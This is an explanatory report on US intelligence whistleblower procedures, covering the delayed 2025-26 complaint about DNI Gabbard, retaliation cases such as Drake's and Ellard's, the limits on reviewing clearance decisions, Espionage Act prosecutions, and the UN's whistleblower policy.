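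Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the complainant's lawyers to ODNI, gives the fullest chronology. It largely agrees with Fox's letter to Congress of 2 February 2026, which Bertrand (2026) describes in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The complainant sends the ICIG's office a one-page complaint. |
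| 21 May | The complainant completes the submission with classified evidence that investigators had requested. |
| 4 June | Tamara Johnson, the acting ICIG, decides that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot determine whether they appear credible. |
| 6 June | The complainant asks to go to the intelligence committees directly. Johnson's office asks the DNI for security directions. |
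| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds that the allegation about the restricted report does not appear credible. She still cannot assess the one about the unreported crime. |
| June 2025 onwards | The ICIG's office asks ODNI about the directions at least once a month. |
| 21 November | The complainant's lawyers write to Gabbard, with copies to both committees. |
| December | Gabbard tells Fox that she had not known about the request, and promises directions as soon as practicable. |
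| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard approves delivery of the complaint to congressional leaders. |
| From 2 February | The ICIG's office shows them copies, which they must read and return. |

The "Gang of Eight" received a heavily redacted version of the complaint eight and a half months after the complainant completed the submission. The group consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior Democrat and Republican on each intelligence committee.

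In this case the procedure failed at the step where the DNI gives the complainant security directions, which the complainant needed before going to the committees directly. Congress had fixed the step that failed in 2019 but set no deadline for this one. It also left the DNI in charge of the directions even when the DNI is the person accused.

Johnson's office also made a mistake. The ICIG is supposed to tell complainants about decisions on their complaint within three days, but this complainant did not learn of the 9 June finding until February 2026. Fox wrote that the finding had "no legal effect" on the complainant's right to approach the committees, so the silence probably did not cause the delay. But the complainant argued for months without knowing that the ICIG had rejected half of the case.

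Johnson's independence was also in question while her office had the complaint. On 9 May 2025 Gabbard had placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office, where he still reported to her. Representative Stephen Lynch wrote to Johnson that this raised "troubling questions" about the office's independence. Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, replied that Kirk had found intentional politicisation by the ICIG's team. Whistleblower Aid mentions the appointment in its letter but does not allege that Kirk took part in handling the complaint.

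### The defence, tested against the statute

Gabbard's office denied that it had withheld anything, and gave several reasons why the complaint took so long to reach Congress.

Its best-known argument is that the watchdog had found the complaint not credible. Coleman added that Gabbard had not chosen that watchdog, who took up the post while Biden was president. The finding does rebut the accusation that Gabbard missed the seven-day deadline for forwarding a complaint, because that deadline applies only to complaints that appear credible. But it cannot justify withholding the directions, since the employee needs them precisely when the ICIG has not found the complaint credible. The finding also covered only one of the two allegations.

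The office also said, with some justification, that the classified material needed a long legal review. Fox called the underlying intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern complaint, and wrote that the agency responsible would normally brief the Gang of Eight on such a report only orally. ODNI's general counsel blamed the complainant for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The complainant's lawyers reply that the first submission was a single page with none of the specially restricted material, and that investigators asked for the rest.

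Whoever is right about the form, sensitivity is a weak reason to give no directions for eight months, though it is a reason to give careful ones. Fox's office had hand-carried another very sensitive complaint to Congress in 2020, so it had a precedent. Once Gabbard approved delivery on 30 January, the first lawmakers were reading this complaint within three days.

The government shutdown explains even less of the delay. It lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025, but the request for directions dated from 6 June. ODNI had almost four months to act before the shutdown and more than two months after it. Gabbard gave Fox a different explanation, saying that her acting general counsel had never told her the request was outstanding. If that is true, one lawyer's failure to pass on a message was enough to stop the complaint, and nothing in the statute prevents this from happening again.

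ODNI's strongest legal point is that the law sets no time limit for the directions. The complainant's lawyers conceded that this "might be technically correct" but argued that nobody could reasonably read the law as allowing an unlimited delay. They seem right about what Congress intended, but that intention is difficult to enforce without a deadline. The bill for fiscal year 2027 would address this by requiring security guidance within seven days.

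In its reply of 7 February, ODNI said that showing the complaint to the Gang of Eight had satisfied its duties to Congress. But the statute also gives the employee a right to submit the complaint to either or both intelligence committees by contacting them directly. This right matters here because the complainant disputed Fox's description of the allegations and wanted to explain them in person. According to Newsday, ODNI's lawyers warned that the complainant or their attorney might break the law by mishandling classified information. The lawyers added that this procedure did not let the two appear before Congress, though there might be other ways to do so.

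### Executive privilege and how the matter ended

After reading the complaint, members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report behind it. ODNI refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, a president's claimed power to keep certain communications confidential. A 13 February email applied the privilege to "portions" of the intelligence, according to Raw Story's *Trump employs 'rarely used' tactic to keep bombshell complaint on lockdown*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, called the tactic "rarely used".

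Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, challenged the claim of executive privilege in a letter of 24 February, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner published in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). Executive privilege usually protects deliberations between a president and senior advisers. Press reports had described the intelligence as an intercepted conversation between foreigners about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this from the redacted complaint, but argued that if the reports were true, no privilege could apply because Kushner was not a senior administration official. They also asked whether Trump had personally asserted the privilege, and if not, who had.

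The privilege claim shows a limit of the whistleblower statute. The law gives Congress a way to receive a complaint, but a committee must bargain with the executive for the evidence needed to check it, as it would for any other document. Johnson could not assess one of the allegations even with classified evidence, so lawmakers with a redacted complaint and no report had little chance of assessing it themselves.

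The complainant still had no directions for meeting the committees when Warner and Himes wrote. The lawyers had threatened on 11 February to go to court. Courts cannot review what the DNI does under this procedure, so the lawyers would have had to persuade a judge that failing to act is different from acting. Gabbard left office in June 2026, and Bill Pulte was due to take over as acting DNI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill*). It is not clear whether the complainant ever received directions or met the committees.

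### Complaints that never reach the DNI

A complaint can also fail earlier, during the ICIG's review. Fox wrote to Congress that if the complaint about Gabbard had come to him, he would probably have found it was not an urgent concern. He let it proceed because he felt bound to respect Johnson's decision. According to his office's flowchart, a finding of "not urgent" ends the process, so the Gang of Eight saw this complaint partly because it arrived before Fox took office.

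The ICIG may also lack the evidence to decide. In January 2026 Fox received a complaint about how one intelligence agency had investigated ODNI staff over a leaked memorandum. He asked the agency for its records, and one of his investigators asked the agency's inspector general whether that office had any reviews of the matter. The office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had started its own review eight days earlier. When the 14 days ran out, Fox was not confident that his team had what it needed.

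Fox did not tell the committee what he decided, but his office sent Congress none of the seven complaints it received in that half-year. It rejected one partly because the complainant had no "direct, firsthand knowledge" of what officials intended, and then received further evidence after the 14 days had passed, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. This may or may not be the complaint in Fox's testimony. The deadline exists to get complaints to Congress quickly, but it can reward an agency that delays, because the ICIG may already have ended the process if the evidence arrives on day 15.

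Fox wants Congress to give his office criminal investigators and an enforceable right to inspect every agency's systems. He blames the delays mostly on career officers who put loyalty to their agency above the law. His written statement does not mention the complaint about Gabbard, which was delayed in the DNI's own office.

### Can the watchdogs be independent?

Atkinson wrote to Congress knowing that the president could dismiss him, and his successors know that Trump has since dismissed inspectors general on a much larger scale. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired about 17 of them by email. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the total had reached nearly 20 by June 2026 and that the administration had also put a hold on funding for the inspectors general's council.

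Federal law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Pentagon, whose office was responsible for urgent complaints from the NSA and the other defence intelligence agencies. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the plaintiffs, because Trump could give notice and fire them again a month later. The notice rule therefore gives inspectors general little job security, though having to wait and explain may deter a president from a dismissal that would look bad in public.

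The ICIG post became vacant shortly before Trump's inauguration in 2025, so he did not have to fire anyone to fill it. He nominated Fox, whose previous job, according to ODNI, was senior adviser to Gabbard. The Senate confirmed Fox on 7 October 2025. Overseeing a former boss is an obvious conflict of interest, and it makes Fox's doubts about the complaint against Gabbard look worse. But he acted more independently than this background would suggest. He kept asking for the directions, raised them with Gabbard in person, and told Congress in writing what she had said.

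Fox's office has also moved from a leased commercial building into five smaller offices on ODNI premises. It says the move saves money and makes the office easier for whistleblowers to reach. But ODNI staff filed 111 of the 318 complaints the office opened in the six months to March 2026, more than any other group, and some of them might prefer not to visit the watchdog in their employer's building.

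In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described a different weakness in its report *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026). The inspectors general's council has a committee that investigates complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff. This committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025. A programme manager passed on 460 of them for review, and the committee completed 15 investigations. Its rules called for a lawyer to check every complaint the manager dismissed as frivolous, but the chair dropped this check in January 2021.

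GAO estimated that only 24% of cases met all the time limits for opening and review. Five full investigations that it examined closely took between 427 and 1,246 days, although the law allows 150. In some cases the committee's final report departed from the investigators' conclusions without explaining why in detail. Five investigations are too few to generalise from, but an employee who believes that an inspector general suppressed their complaint cannot expect a quick answer from this committee.

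These findings do not justify the dismissals. GAO studied slow and poorly documented procedures and recommended eight fixes, all of which the council accepted. The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* reports that Republicans on the House Oversight Committee have gone further, warning that they might take the job of investigating inspectors general away from the council. A House bill would abolish the council, and a coalition of nonprofits opposes it in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). Whistleblowers are in danger if nobody can discipline an inspector general, but also if the president can dismiss one at will. A working disciplinary committee would let Congress protect good inspectors general from dismissal without also protecting bad ones.

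### Did the system work?

One can reasonably defend the system because both complaints reached Congress. In 2019 the committees had the complaint 44 days after the whistleblower filed it, in time for Congress to investigate a sitting president. In 2026 leaders of both parties read a complaint based on exceptionally secret intelligence, and the complainant had used only official channels. Two successive watchdogs had doubts about that complaint, so the delay may have done the public little harm. Gabbard's office denied that there had been any delay.

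The weakness of this argument is that the DNI's compliance with the procedure did not bring either complaint to light. In 2019, disclosure required Atkinson's letter and a subpoena from a House majority opposed to the president. In the later case, Warner said the Gang of Eight had negotiated with Gabbard for six months, which means congressional leaders knew about the complaint and still could not get it. Lawyers were also pressing for it, and The Wall Street Journal revealed its existence on the day the first lawmakers read it.

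Most complainants could not count on that much help. An allegation about a president or a DNI interests the opposition party and the press, but one about a mid-level programme manager may interest nobody outside the agency. If the DNI's office were slow to give directions to one of the other complainants in Fox's count of 52, the public would probably never hear of it.

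## What happens when US intelligence staff face retaliation?

In September 2002 three retired NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Trailblazer, the agency's new system for sifting intercepted phone calls and emails. Diane Roark, who had monitored the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee, joined the complaint. They argued that Trailblazer wasted money and that the NSA had passed over ThinThread, a cheaper system with stronger safeguards for Americans' privacy.

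Thomas Drake, a senior executive still at the NSA, backed them. He gave the investigators "volumes of information", according to International Business Times UK's *Edward Snowden demands 'iron-clad' whistleblower protections*. The inspector general's office finished an audit in December 2004, and a redacted version released years later supports much of the criticism about waste. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. The complaint had reached someone who took it seriously, but this did not protect the people who made it.

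### From the official channel to an indictment

Drake later alleged that the NSA had moved him into more and more marginal roles in 2004 and 2005 to punish him for helping with the audit. He lost faith in official channels and began writing to a reporter at The Baltimore Sun, which published articles in 2006 about Trailblazer's failures. Drake has always said that he gave the reporter nothing classified.

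By then the FBI was looking for a different source, the one behind The New York Times's December 2005 revelation that the NSA was eavesdropping on Americans without warrants. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of the four people who had made the 2002 complaint, though prosecutors never charged any of them. On 28 November they searched Drake's. The NSA suspended his access to top secret material that day and put him on leave the next. In April 2008 it proposed to revoke his clearance and dismiss him, and he left two days later.

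Prosecutors indicted Drake in April 2010 on ten felony counts that carried up to 35 years in prison. Five counts, under the Espionage Act of 1917, accused him of keeping national defence documents at home, not of giving them to anyone. In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer, and received a year's probation and community service. The judge called it "unconscionable" that the government had taken more than two years to indict him after searching Drake's home. The only work Drake could find was in an Apple store, according to POGO's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation*.

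The dates suggest a more complicated path from Drake's complaint to his prosecution than people often describe. If managers punished him for helping the auditors, the most likely evidence is the changes to his duties, which began before he contacted the newspaper. The NSA suspended his access on the day of an FBI search, as it probably would have done to anyone in that situation. The law gave him little protection against either action, because the 1998 act did not forbid reprisals and he left more than four years before President Obama's directive forbade them.

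### John Crane's account

If true, John Crane's account links the complaint directly to Drake's prosecution. Crane was the Pentagon's assistant inspector general responsible for protecting whistleblowers until the office fired him in 2013. In May 2016 he said publicly that senior colleagues had given Drake's name to the Justice Department, destroyed records that might have helped Drake's defence, and misled the court about it. Government Executive reported that he also accused them of altering audits under political pressure. Fortune's *Edward Snowden Might Have Had No Choice But to Leak* (2016) reports Crane's view that whistleblower protections had become a "trap" for Drake.

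Drake's lawyers had made a similar allegation in December 2010. They told the inspector general's office that the criminal charges rested "in part, or entirely," on information Drake had given it, according to Truthout's *Source Reveals How Pentagon Ruined Whistleblower's Life*. If a watchdog can pass a witness's evidence to prosecutors, witnesses take a greater risk the more fully they cooperate.

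Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation* reports two developments that lend Crane some support. In July 2016 Dan Meyer, a former ombudsman in the same office, claimed that he too had suffered retaliation, for exposing attempts to manipulate a report about a former defence secretary. In March 2016 the Office of Special Counsel announced evidence that the Pentagon watchdog had destroyed documents related to Drake's prosecution. It saw a "substantial likelihood" of a violation of law and referred the matter to the Justice Department. Such a referral is a reason to investigate but does not establish that anyone committed a crime.

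The official position was that the inspector general's office had destroyed the documents under a standard retention policy before prosecutors charged Drake. The same office reviewed his retaliation complaint and did not uphold it. Its finding carries less weight than another body's would, because Drake was accusing the office itself of betraying him.

### The panel that ruled against an inspector general

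The 2012 directive was meant to solve this problem by letting outsiders review an agency's decision. Its first test was the case of an NSA employee who had told the Pentagon's hotline that the agency was overspending on a conference in Nashville. In 2013 George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, learned the employee's name. He then allegedly denied the employee a post in his investigations office, according to Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016).

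The Pentagon's inspector general investigated and could not substantiate the claim. The employee appealed to Charles McCullough, then the ICIG, who convened the first external review panel and then stepped aside because Ellard had once been his boss. The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Treasury and the CIA made up the panel. They could have relied on the Pentagon's file, but they interviewed witnesses and weighed the evidence themselves. In May 2016, after eight months, they found that Ellard had retaliated.

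Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, quickly gave the whistleblower their job back and sent Ellard a notice of proposed dismissal, as POGO understood it in *Defense Secretary Mattis Urged to Review Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2017). Ellard appealed to Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, who left office in January 2017 without deciding.

An assistant secretary of defence then rejected the panel's finding. In a memorandum quoted by Ellard's lawyer, the official concluded that Ellard had played no part in the hiring decision and called the panel's evidence of a retaliatory motive "so circumstantial and speculative that it lacks probity". In July 2017 the Pentagon confirmed that Ellard still worked for the NSA, and his lawyer said he was teaching at the National War College, according to the Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017).

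Patrick Eddington, who wrote that article, thinks the panel was probably right, mainly because of the Pentagon watchdog's record in the Drake and Crane cases. That record is a reason to distrust the Pentagon, but it is weak evidence about what Ellard did. The government has published neither the panel's report nor the memorandum, so outsiders cannot judge which is better reasoned. The process seems to have turned out well for the whistleblower. But the only three reviewers from outside the Defense Department found retaliation, and an official inside the department was able to overrule them on whether Ellard should face any consequences.

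### Could Edward Snowden have used the official route?

In 2014, before the panel ruled, Ellard told an audience at Georgetown University that Edward Snowden would have had the same protection as other NSA employees, who make about a thousand reports a year to the agency's hotline. "Snowden could have come to me", he said. Common Dreams (2016) reported that Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton also argued that Snowden should have used official channels.

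Snowden could have filed a complaint, because the 1998 act covered contractors like him. But Ellard was wrong that Snowden would have been protected, because the law did not protect intelligence contractors from dismissal until 2018.

It is disputed whether Snowden tried to raise his concerns internally. He says he did so in emails to superiors, and POGO notes that NBC claimed to have verified this. In 2014 the government released the only relevant email it said it could find, in which Snowden asked NSA lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute. That is at most a hint of a concern, and nobody reading it would have known that he objected to a surveillance programme.

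Even without retaliation, a proper complaint from Snowden to an inspector general might have failed. The NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, but a secret court had approved this and the intelligence committees knew about it. Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, thought his office might have explained to Snowden "his misperceptions, his lack of understanding of what we do". An honest inspector general could have reviewed the programme in 2013, found that all the proper people had approved it, and sent Snowden away. Yet in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorise the collection.

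This argument covers only part of what Snowden did. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Even a generous whistleblower law would be unlikely to protect someone who took those documents.

Snowden's distrust of the official route was reasonable in 2013. He knew what had happened to Drake, and he could not have pointed to anyone the new panels had helped, because their first finding was three years away. He said of going to the press that "at least you've got a chance". Crane's revelations later led some commentators to conclude that Snowden was right to avoid the official route. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) makes the case in its title, and Common Dreams maintained that he could not have blown the whistle any other way. That goes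 too far, because Drake's troubles began before the 2012 directive and the FBI searched his home only after he had contacted a newspaper.

### How often do retaliation claims succeed?

The most damaging figures come from a review that the ICIG's office never published. In 2016 the office assigned six inspectors to examine how intelligence agencies were handling retaliation claims. The Daily Beast's *US Intelligence Shut Downs Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* reports that they counted 190 claims made to the inspectors general of six agencies between 2010 and 2016. In the table below, the row above the total shows the claims left after subtracting those from the three agencies for which the article gives figures.

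| Agency | Claims received | Claims investigated |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 62 | 13 |
| NSA | 56 | 12 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 50 | 19 |
| The other three combined | 22 | 17 |
| Total | 190 | 61 |

The inspectors general ruled 57 of the 61 investigated claims unsubstantiated. They upheld one, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, after 742 days. That one claim is about 0.5% of the claims received, or 1.7% of the investigations that reached a result. The CIA had sent another 21 claims to other offices, mostly the one that handles discrimination. The count begins in 2010, but agencies started applying the 2012 directive only in mid-2013, so some of these employees had no specific protection when they complained. The count probably leaves out the Ellard case, because the Pentagon's inspector general handled it.

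A low success rate is not enough to determine how many people the system wronged. Suppose two agencies each receive 100 claims and uphold one, which is justified. Both have a success rate of 1%, but if two claims were justified at the first agency and 50 at the second, the first wrongly rejected one person's claim and the second wrongly rejected 49. Someone independent would have to review a sample of the rejected claims to find the difference.

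The inspectors had started to look at the quality of the investigations, and their findings suggest that the agencies rejected at least some good claims. Rob Johnson, a former deputy ICIG, said that in a couple of cases investigators had not interviewed witnesses they should have. In other cases, offices took no action. Some inspectors general were unsure what standard of proof applied. Their offices also had little incentive to find retaliation, because they were judged mainly on how much money they saved, and a successful claim could cost the government back pay and legal fees.

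The review ended in April 2017, after Wayne Stone, the acting ICIG, learned that one of the six inspectors was a CIA officer suing the agency for retaliation under the alias James Pars. Pars said that after he complained about his superior at a base in Afghanistan, the CIA sent him home eight months early with a bad performance review, and that nobody at the agency would then give him a suitable job. He had not told the ICIG's office about the lawsuit. Stone removed him and stopped the whole review the next day.

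Removing Pars was justified because he had an obvious conflict of interest, but discarding the data is harder to justify. Johnson argued that one inspector could hardly contaminate a report based on verifiable numbers. The review's harsher conclusions deserve more caution, because Pars reportedly wrote the memo that said complainants had a "minimal chance" of a timely and complete decision. According to an official memorandum, there was also pressure in the other direction, as the office's general counsel had urged the inspectors at the outset to finish quickly and confirm that the directive was working.

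Success rates also leave out undecided complaints like Pars's. The CIA's inspector general had held his complaint for about 630 days when the court docketed his lawsuit, although the directive endorsed a limit of 240. A panel reviews only finished cases, so an agency can prevent a review by never ruling. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit because the directive does not allow employees to sue.

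GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), an audit published three years later, is more reliable but measures caseloads and the length of investigations instead. It covered the inspectors general of six intelligence bodies, including the ICIG. They received 5,794 complaints in the two years to September 2018 and opened 960 investigations. By August 2019 they had closed 873, and the average time taken ranged from 113 to 410 days across the offices. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days.

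Those figures cover complaints of every kind, so they don't show the success rate of retaliation claims. A complaint that was never investigated may have been weak or may have belonged elsewhere. GAO also read a selection of retaliation files and found that three of the six offices had not consistently recorded whether they told complainants what was happening to their cases. Complainants need this information because the deadline for requesting a panel runs from the agency's final decision. The offices accepted GAO's 23 recommendations and have carried out most of them.

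The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report • October 2024* (2025) covers the six months to March 2025. In that period, the office received ten new requests for panels, closed three and had 27 under initial assessment. It sent one case back to an agency for more work and passed another to a different inspector general because it had carried out the investigation itself. No panel issued a decision. A year later, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, the backlog had barely changed, and one panel was open but still waiting for its members to be assigned.

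Those requests come only from people who exhausted their agency's process and still had the energy to appeal. We can't tell from the numbers how many deserved a panel, but delay is bad for employees whether or not their appeals have merit. By late 2016, more than three years after the scheme began, POGO counted about 18 appeals and one panel. In the six months to March 2026, a former employee accused an officer of improperly refusing someone a panel. The ICIG's office ruled that the former employee had no standing to use the urgent-concern process, but it reviewed how it was running the panels.

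The office also investigates some retaliation claims itself. In the same six months, it completed six investigations and partly upheld one claim, from an ODNI employee who alleged two denied promotions and some unpaid work. Four of the six have 2023 case numbers, so they must have taken about two years or longer. The rate of one success in six is not comparable with one in 190, because the six had already passed an initial screening. The total is also so small that a single different result would double the rate or reduce it to zero.

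### Why losing a clearance can end a career

An agency can remove an intelligence employee without proving misconduct by withdrawing their security clearance and then dismissing them because the job requires one. The employee usually loses access to their office and computer first, and may then spend months on leave while security staff investigate. They will struggle to find similar work, because other agencies and contractors also need cleared staff and can see the revocation. A surveillance engineer may not be able to describe their experience to an employer that doesn't require a clearance.

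An agency may not need to formally revoke anything to retaliate against a contractor. In one of the six cases, a contractor alleged that two ODNI employees had cut off the contractor's access to computer systems, blocked them from taking a polygraph test and recommended that the company end their contract. The ICIG's office did not substantiate the claim. If it had been true, the company would still have made the final decision to dismiss the contractor, so the officials could have denied firing anyone.

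Investigators can sometimes prove that an official targeted a whistleblower's security clearance as punishment. In October 2024, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* upheld a complaint against a Navy official at Fort Meade, Maryland, who had recommended revoking a whistleblower's eligibility for access to classified information.

Courts are much less willing to review clearance decisions because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' cases. The Court ruled that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether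 the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not decide whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance.

The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting whether a person might give away secrets, which an outside judge is badly placed to do. This reasoning is persuasive for someone like Egan, who was not a whistleblower. It is weaker when an employee says the security concern is a pretext, because the question is then the official's motive, and courts routinely examine employers' motives. But an agency can nearly always describe its motive as a security concern, and a judge who tests that explanation soon has to assess the concern itself.

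Lower courts have applied *Egan* broadly, with exceptions mainly for claims that the government violated the Constitution. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked the Trump administration from revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the 2019 whistleblower. The judge found that the government was punishing Zaid for representing its opponents and had not assessed him individually. Because the ruling was preliminary and concerned a lawyer, it gives an ordinary analyst with a disputed security file little to rely on.

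Congress could change this. *Egan* left room for Congress to provide specifically for outside review, but in the 2014 act Congress kept the courts out.

### Allegations from 2025 and 2026

On 5 October 2026 Jill Fields, a former supervisory intelligence analyst at the FBI's Los Angeles office, told a Senate subcommittee that reprisal had forced her out. She alleges that in early 2025 a colleague told her that Emil Bove, then the acting deputy attorney general, had ordered investigations into people protesting against immigration enforcement at federal buildings, without any sign that they had committed a crime. Fields objected internally and faced retaliation for it, according to *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), a letter from the Government Accountability Project, which represents her.

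Nobody has proved either the order or the reprisal. Fields heard about the order second-hand and says that supervisors encouraged staff not to put things in writing. If she is right, the lack of documents will make both allegations harder to prove.

Fields has one advantage over a CIA or NSA analyst, because FBI employees have their own whistleblower law and can take some retaliation claims to the Merit Systems Protection Board. It is still unclear when they can do this, and GAO has asked Congress to clarify. GAO also wants the Justice Department to update its training and policy on retaliatory clearance decisions. But the fact that the Board can hear some FBI claims undermines the argument that only an agency can judge claims from people who work with secrets.

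In a case from the ICIG's 2025 series, an ODNI employee similarly alleged that a senior official had disciplined them and changed their duties in reprisal for nine protected disclosures. The ICIG's office found the claim unsubstantiated. Fox, Gabbard's former adviser, was in charge when the office closed the case, so the employee might reasonably have wanted someone else to decide it.

### What happens to people who go to the press

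An employee who gives up on the official routes and takes secrets to a newspaper loses whatever protection they had and risks prison. The main charge is usually under section 793 of the Espionage Act, which covers anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it. Keeping such documents without authority is also a crime, and Drake was charged with it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

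The act allows no public-interest defence, so a defendant cannot win by showing that the documents exposed a crime or that the public benefited from seeing them. When the charge concerns documents, prosecutors generally do not have to prove that the defendant meant to harm the United States. Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defence magazine in 1984 and said he wanted Americans to understand the threat. A jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1988. Judges can consider motive at sentencing, but the defendant still has a felony conviction.

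The government's best argument for this rule is that an individual employee rarely knows enough to judge the damage. A document that looks like evidence of wrongdoing may also identify a source or reveal which communications the NSA can read. A trial about the value of a leak could also force prosecutors to disclose more secrets to show the harm. The drawback is that the statute treats someone who exposes an illegal programme much like someone who leaks for money, and lets prosecutors decide which of them to charge.

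Canada's secrecy law allows intelligence staff to argue in their defence that they revealed a crime in the public interest, but normally only if they first reported it through official channels and got no adequate response. A similar US rule would have given Snowden a reason to file a formal complaint in 2013, and the NSA a reason to answer it. He still faces Espionage Act charges and lives in Russia, and has said that he would return for a trial in which the jury could consider why he leaked the documents.

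## How do UN rules protect staff who report misconduct?

Staff Rule 1.2(c) requires UN employees to report breaches of the organisation's rules and to cooperate with investigations, and it prohibits retaliation against them for doing so. In UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, the UN Ethics Office admits that the rule "does little to allay fears of possible retaliation". Staff have some reason for those fears, because they would have to enforce the protection against the same organisation that grants it.

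### Why staff cannot sue the UN

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives that immunity. UN officials have a narrower immunity, which covers what they say, write and do as part of their job. So if a manager refuses to renew a whistleblower's contract, the whistleblower cannot sue the UN in a national court, and usually cannot sue the manager either.

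Only the Secretary-General can waive an official's immunity, unless the official is the Secretary-General, in which case the Security Council decides. The Convention requires the Secretary-General to waive immunity when it would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the UN's interests, but the Secretary-General judges whether both conditions hold.

Without immunity, a government that disliked a UN report on its prisons could arrest the author or tie the organisation up in lawsuits. Immunity can also protect whistleblowers who accuse a government of wrongdoing in the course of their official work. It is less certain to protect someone who gives an internal document to a reporter, because the UN might not regard that as an official act.

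Because national courts cannot intervene, the UN has to provide its own rules and judges. The whistleblower policy is a Secretary-General's bulletin, an internal rule that the Secretary-General can issue or amend without a vote of the member states. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, asked for better protection in 2005, and it controls the budget and the tribunals' statutes. But the Secretary-General decides who counts as a whistleblower. In the United States, the main protections for intelligence staff are in statutes passed by Congress, which an agency head cannot rewrite.

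### The 2005 policy and its replacements

Under the first policy, issued in 2005, the Ethics Office reviewed complaints of retaliation, sent the credible ones to investigators and made recommendations. That policy was in force in 2015 when the UN suspended Anders Kompass, a human rights official who had passed an internal report to the French authorities.

António Guterres replaced it in January 2017, his first month as Secretary-General. UN News' *Secretary-General Guterres approves updated UN whistleblower protection policy* (2017) lists the main changes:

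- The Ethics Office can take steps to prevent retaliation before it happens.
- The policy protects people who report wrongdoing by contractors, non-UN peacekeepers and others, as well as by staff.
- Staff can ask for a second review if the Ethics Office rejects their complaint.
- Complainants learn what disciplinary measures the UN took against the person who retaliated.

The whistleblower group Government Accountability Project (2017) added that the policy let whistleblowers seek a remedy for retaliation in the UN's internal courts. It welcomed Guterres's stated commitment to protecting whistleblowers, but thought the policy still did not meet the standards the United States had set as a condition for paying its full UN contribution.

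The January version of the policy did not cover consultants or individual contractors, and Guterres gave a working group until the end of June to consider whether to include them. A revision of 28 November 2017, which is now in force, extended protection to them. Its French text is the United Nations' *Protection contre les représailles des personnes qui signalent des manquements* (2017).

UN rules help consultants and contractors less than staff, because the remedies for retaliation do not include renewing a contract or extending it past its original end date. A consultant whose three-month contract ends before they prove retaliation could have no job to return to.

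The revision also made several smaller changes. The United Nations' *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), the January text, mentioned moving only the victim of retaliation, but the Ethics Office can now recommend moving the person accused of it. The Secretary-General must also review the policy every year.

### A case from report to decision

UN Today gives the example of a staff member who reports procurement fraud to the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the UN's internal audit and investigation body. Once OIOS begins interviewing people, the staff member loses their duties and the staff they supervise. Suppose the report went in on 1 March and the duties disappeared on 1 April. If everyone kept to the policy's time limits, the case might go like this:

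1. On 1 May the staff member asks the Ethics Office for protection. They have six months from the day they learned of the retaliation, so the last possible date is 1 October.
2. The Ethics Office requests documents and has them all by 15 May. It then has 30 days, until 14 June, to decide whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence on first review to justify a full investigation.
3. It finds that there is, and refers the matter to OIOS, which has 120 days to investigate. The report is due on 12 October.
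4. The Ethics Office reviews the report and the evidence independently and decides whether retaliation took place. The policy sets no deadline for this. Suppose it finds retaliation on 1 November and recommends that the department restore the duties.
5. The head of the department has 30 days to reply, until 1 December.
6. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Ethics Office can take its recommendation to the Secretary-General. Suppose it does so on 10 December. The Secretary-General must reply by 9 January.

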